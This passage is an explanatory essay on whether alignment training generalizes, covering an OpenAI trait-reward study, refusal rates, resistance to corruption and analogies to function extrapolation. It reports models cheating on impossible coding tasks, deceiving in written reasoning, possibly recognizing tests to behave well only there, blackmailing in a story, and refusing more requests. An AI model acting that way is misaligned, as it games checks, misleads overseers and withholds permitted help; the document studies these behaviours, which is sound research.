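Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether reinforcement learning on good behaviour generalizes as broadly as fine-tuning on bad behaviour. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, and generated difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as law, education and engineering. They used these conversations for 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning and OpenAI's standard mix for the rest. They trained a comparison model on the standard mix alone, with the same amount of computing.

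The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. As an even harder check, the researchers trained another model whose 5 percent came entirely from conversations about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Some of the scores are below, with 1 as the best possible.

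| Test | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference is small enough to be chance, but the improvement in coding is too large for that, and it is hard to explain as a habit learned from medical questions.

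The change came from the rewards rather than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the traits had produced significant improvements on seven of them.

Some of the improvement came from caution. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that both models had answered. The model may also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. It still did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used real user conversations, stripped of private details, but the average gain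 on those 16 was only 3.6 points, so artificial tests may overstate the benefit.

The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both the trained model and a copy from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Both became much worse at medicine, but on general misalignment the earlier copy's score fell by 0.36 and the trained model's by only 0.08. The earlier copy had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not just the 5 percent on good behaviour, so we can't tell from this comparison which part protected the model.

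Models' scores on different alignment tests are too weakly correlated for these results to be explained by a single good character that is stronger in some models than in others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of tests was about 0.1. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one test could easily do badly on another. The tests seem to reflect some of the same underlying traits without all measuring one quantity.

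### How often alignment training generalizes well

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the computations inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but his team investigates misconduct by deployed models.

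Lindsey's judgement is about what usually happens, and these successes do not contradict it, partly because researchers report the methods that worked best. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tried many versions of their data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results show that some training generalizes broadly, but a developer who picks a method without testing it far from the training data should not expect it to do so.

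### Which results the experiments on functions predicted

The cheese result is almost exactly what one would expect from the experiments on pretrained networks, in which identical data led to different continuations when the priors differed. Those experiments also gave reason to expect that a trained value would lose influence as situations became less familiar, and that a model would fall back on patterns from pretraining where safety training had a gap. Rewarding general helpfulness failed, which fits the prediction that varied training does little unless it contains something relevant to learn.

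Findings about function extrapolation were less useful for predicting which training data would work. For a curve, the best way to get the right value at 3π is to add data near 3π. Kutasov and colleagues added data very close to their test, but it helped less than a much smaller set of advice examples. The network may represent advice and action as close together, as π and 3π are when the input is the pair (sin x, cos x). But nobody had measured that closeness beforehand, so this explanation was only fitted to the result afterward. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers a better kind of evidence, because it found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts how misaligned the model will become.

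A training example for a language model can include reasons, such as why the assistant declined to blackmail someone. The experiments on curves have no equivalent, because a measurement of the sine at x = 1 gives only the value, 0.84. In both Anthropic studies, adding explanations had a larger effect than adding correct behaviour alone. An explanation can rule out many wrong generalizations at once, which a single data point inside the training range cannot do.

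The comparison to function extrapolation would fail if models kept pursuing a goal from fine-tuning in situations where their defaults and their pretraining would both lead them to act differently. The model trained on advice comes closest to this, because it declined to blackmail anyone in a story where it had previously done so. But decent characters are also common in pretraining text, and the fine-tuning may have led the model to act like one of them instead of teaching it a new goal. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train a model on a value that hardly anyone in its pretraining text holds, then test how far from the training examples it still acts on that value.
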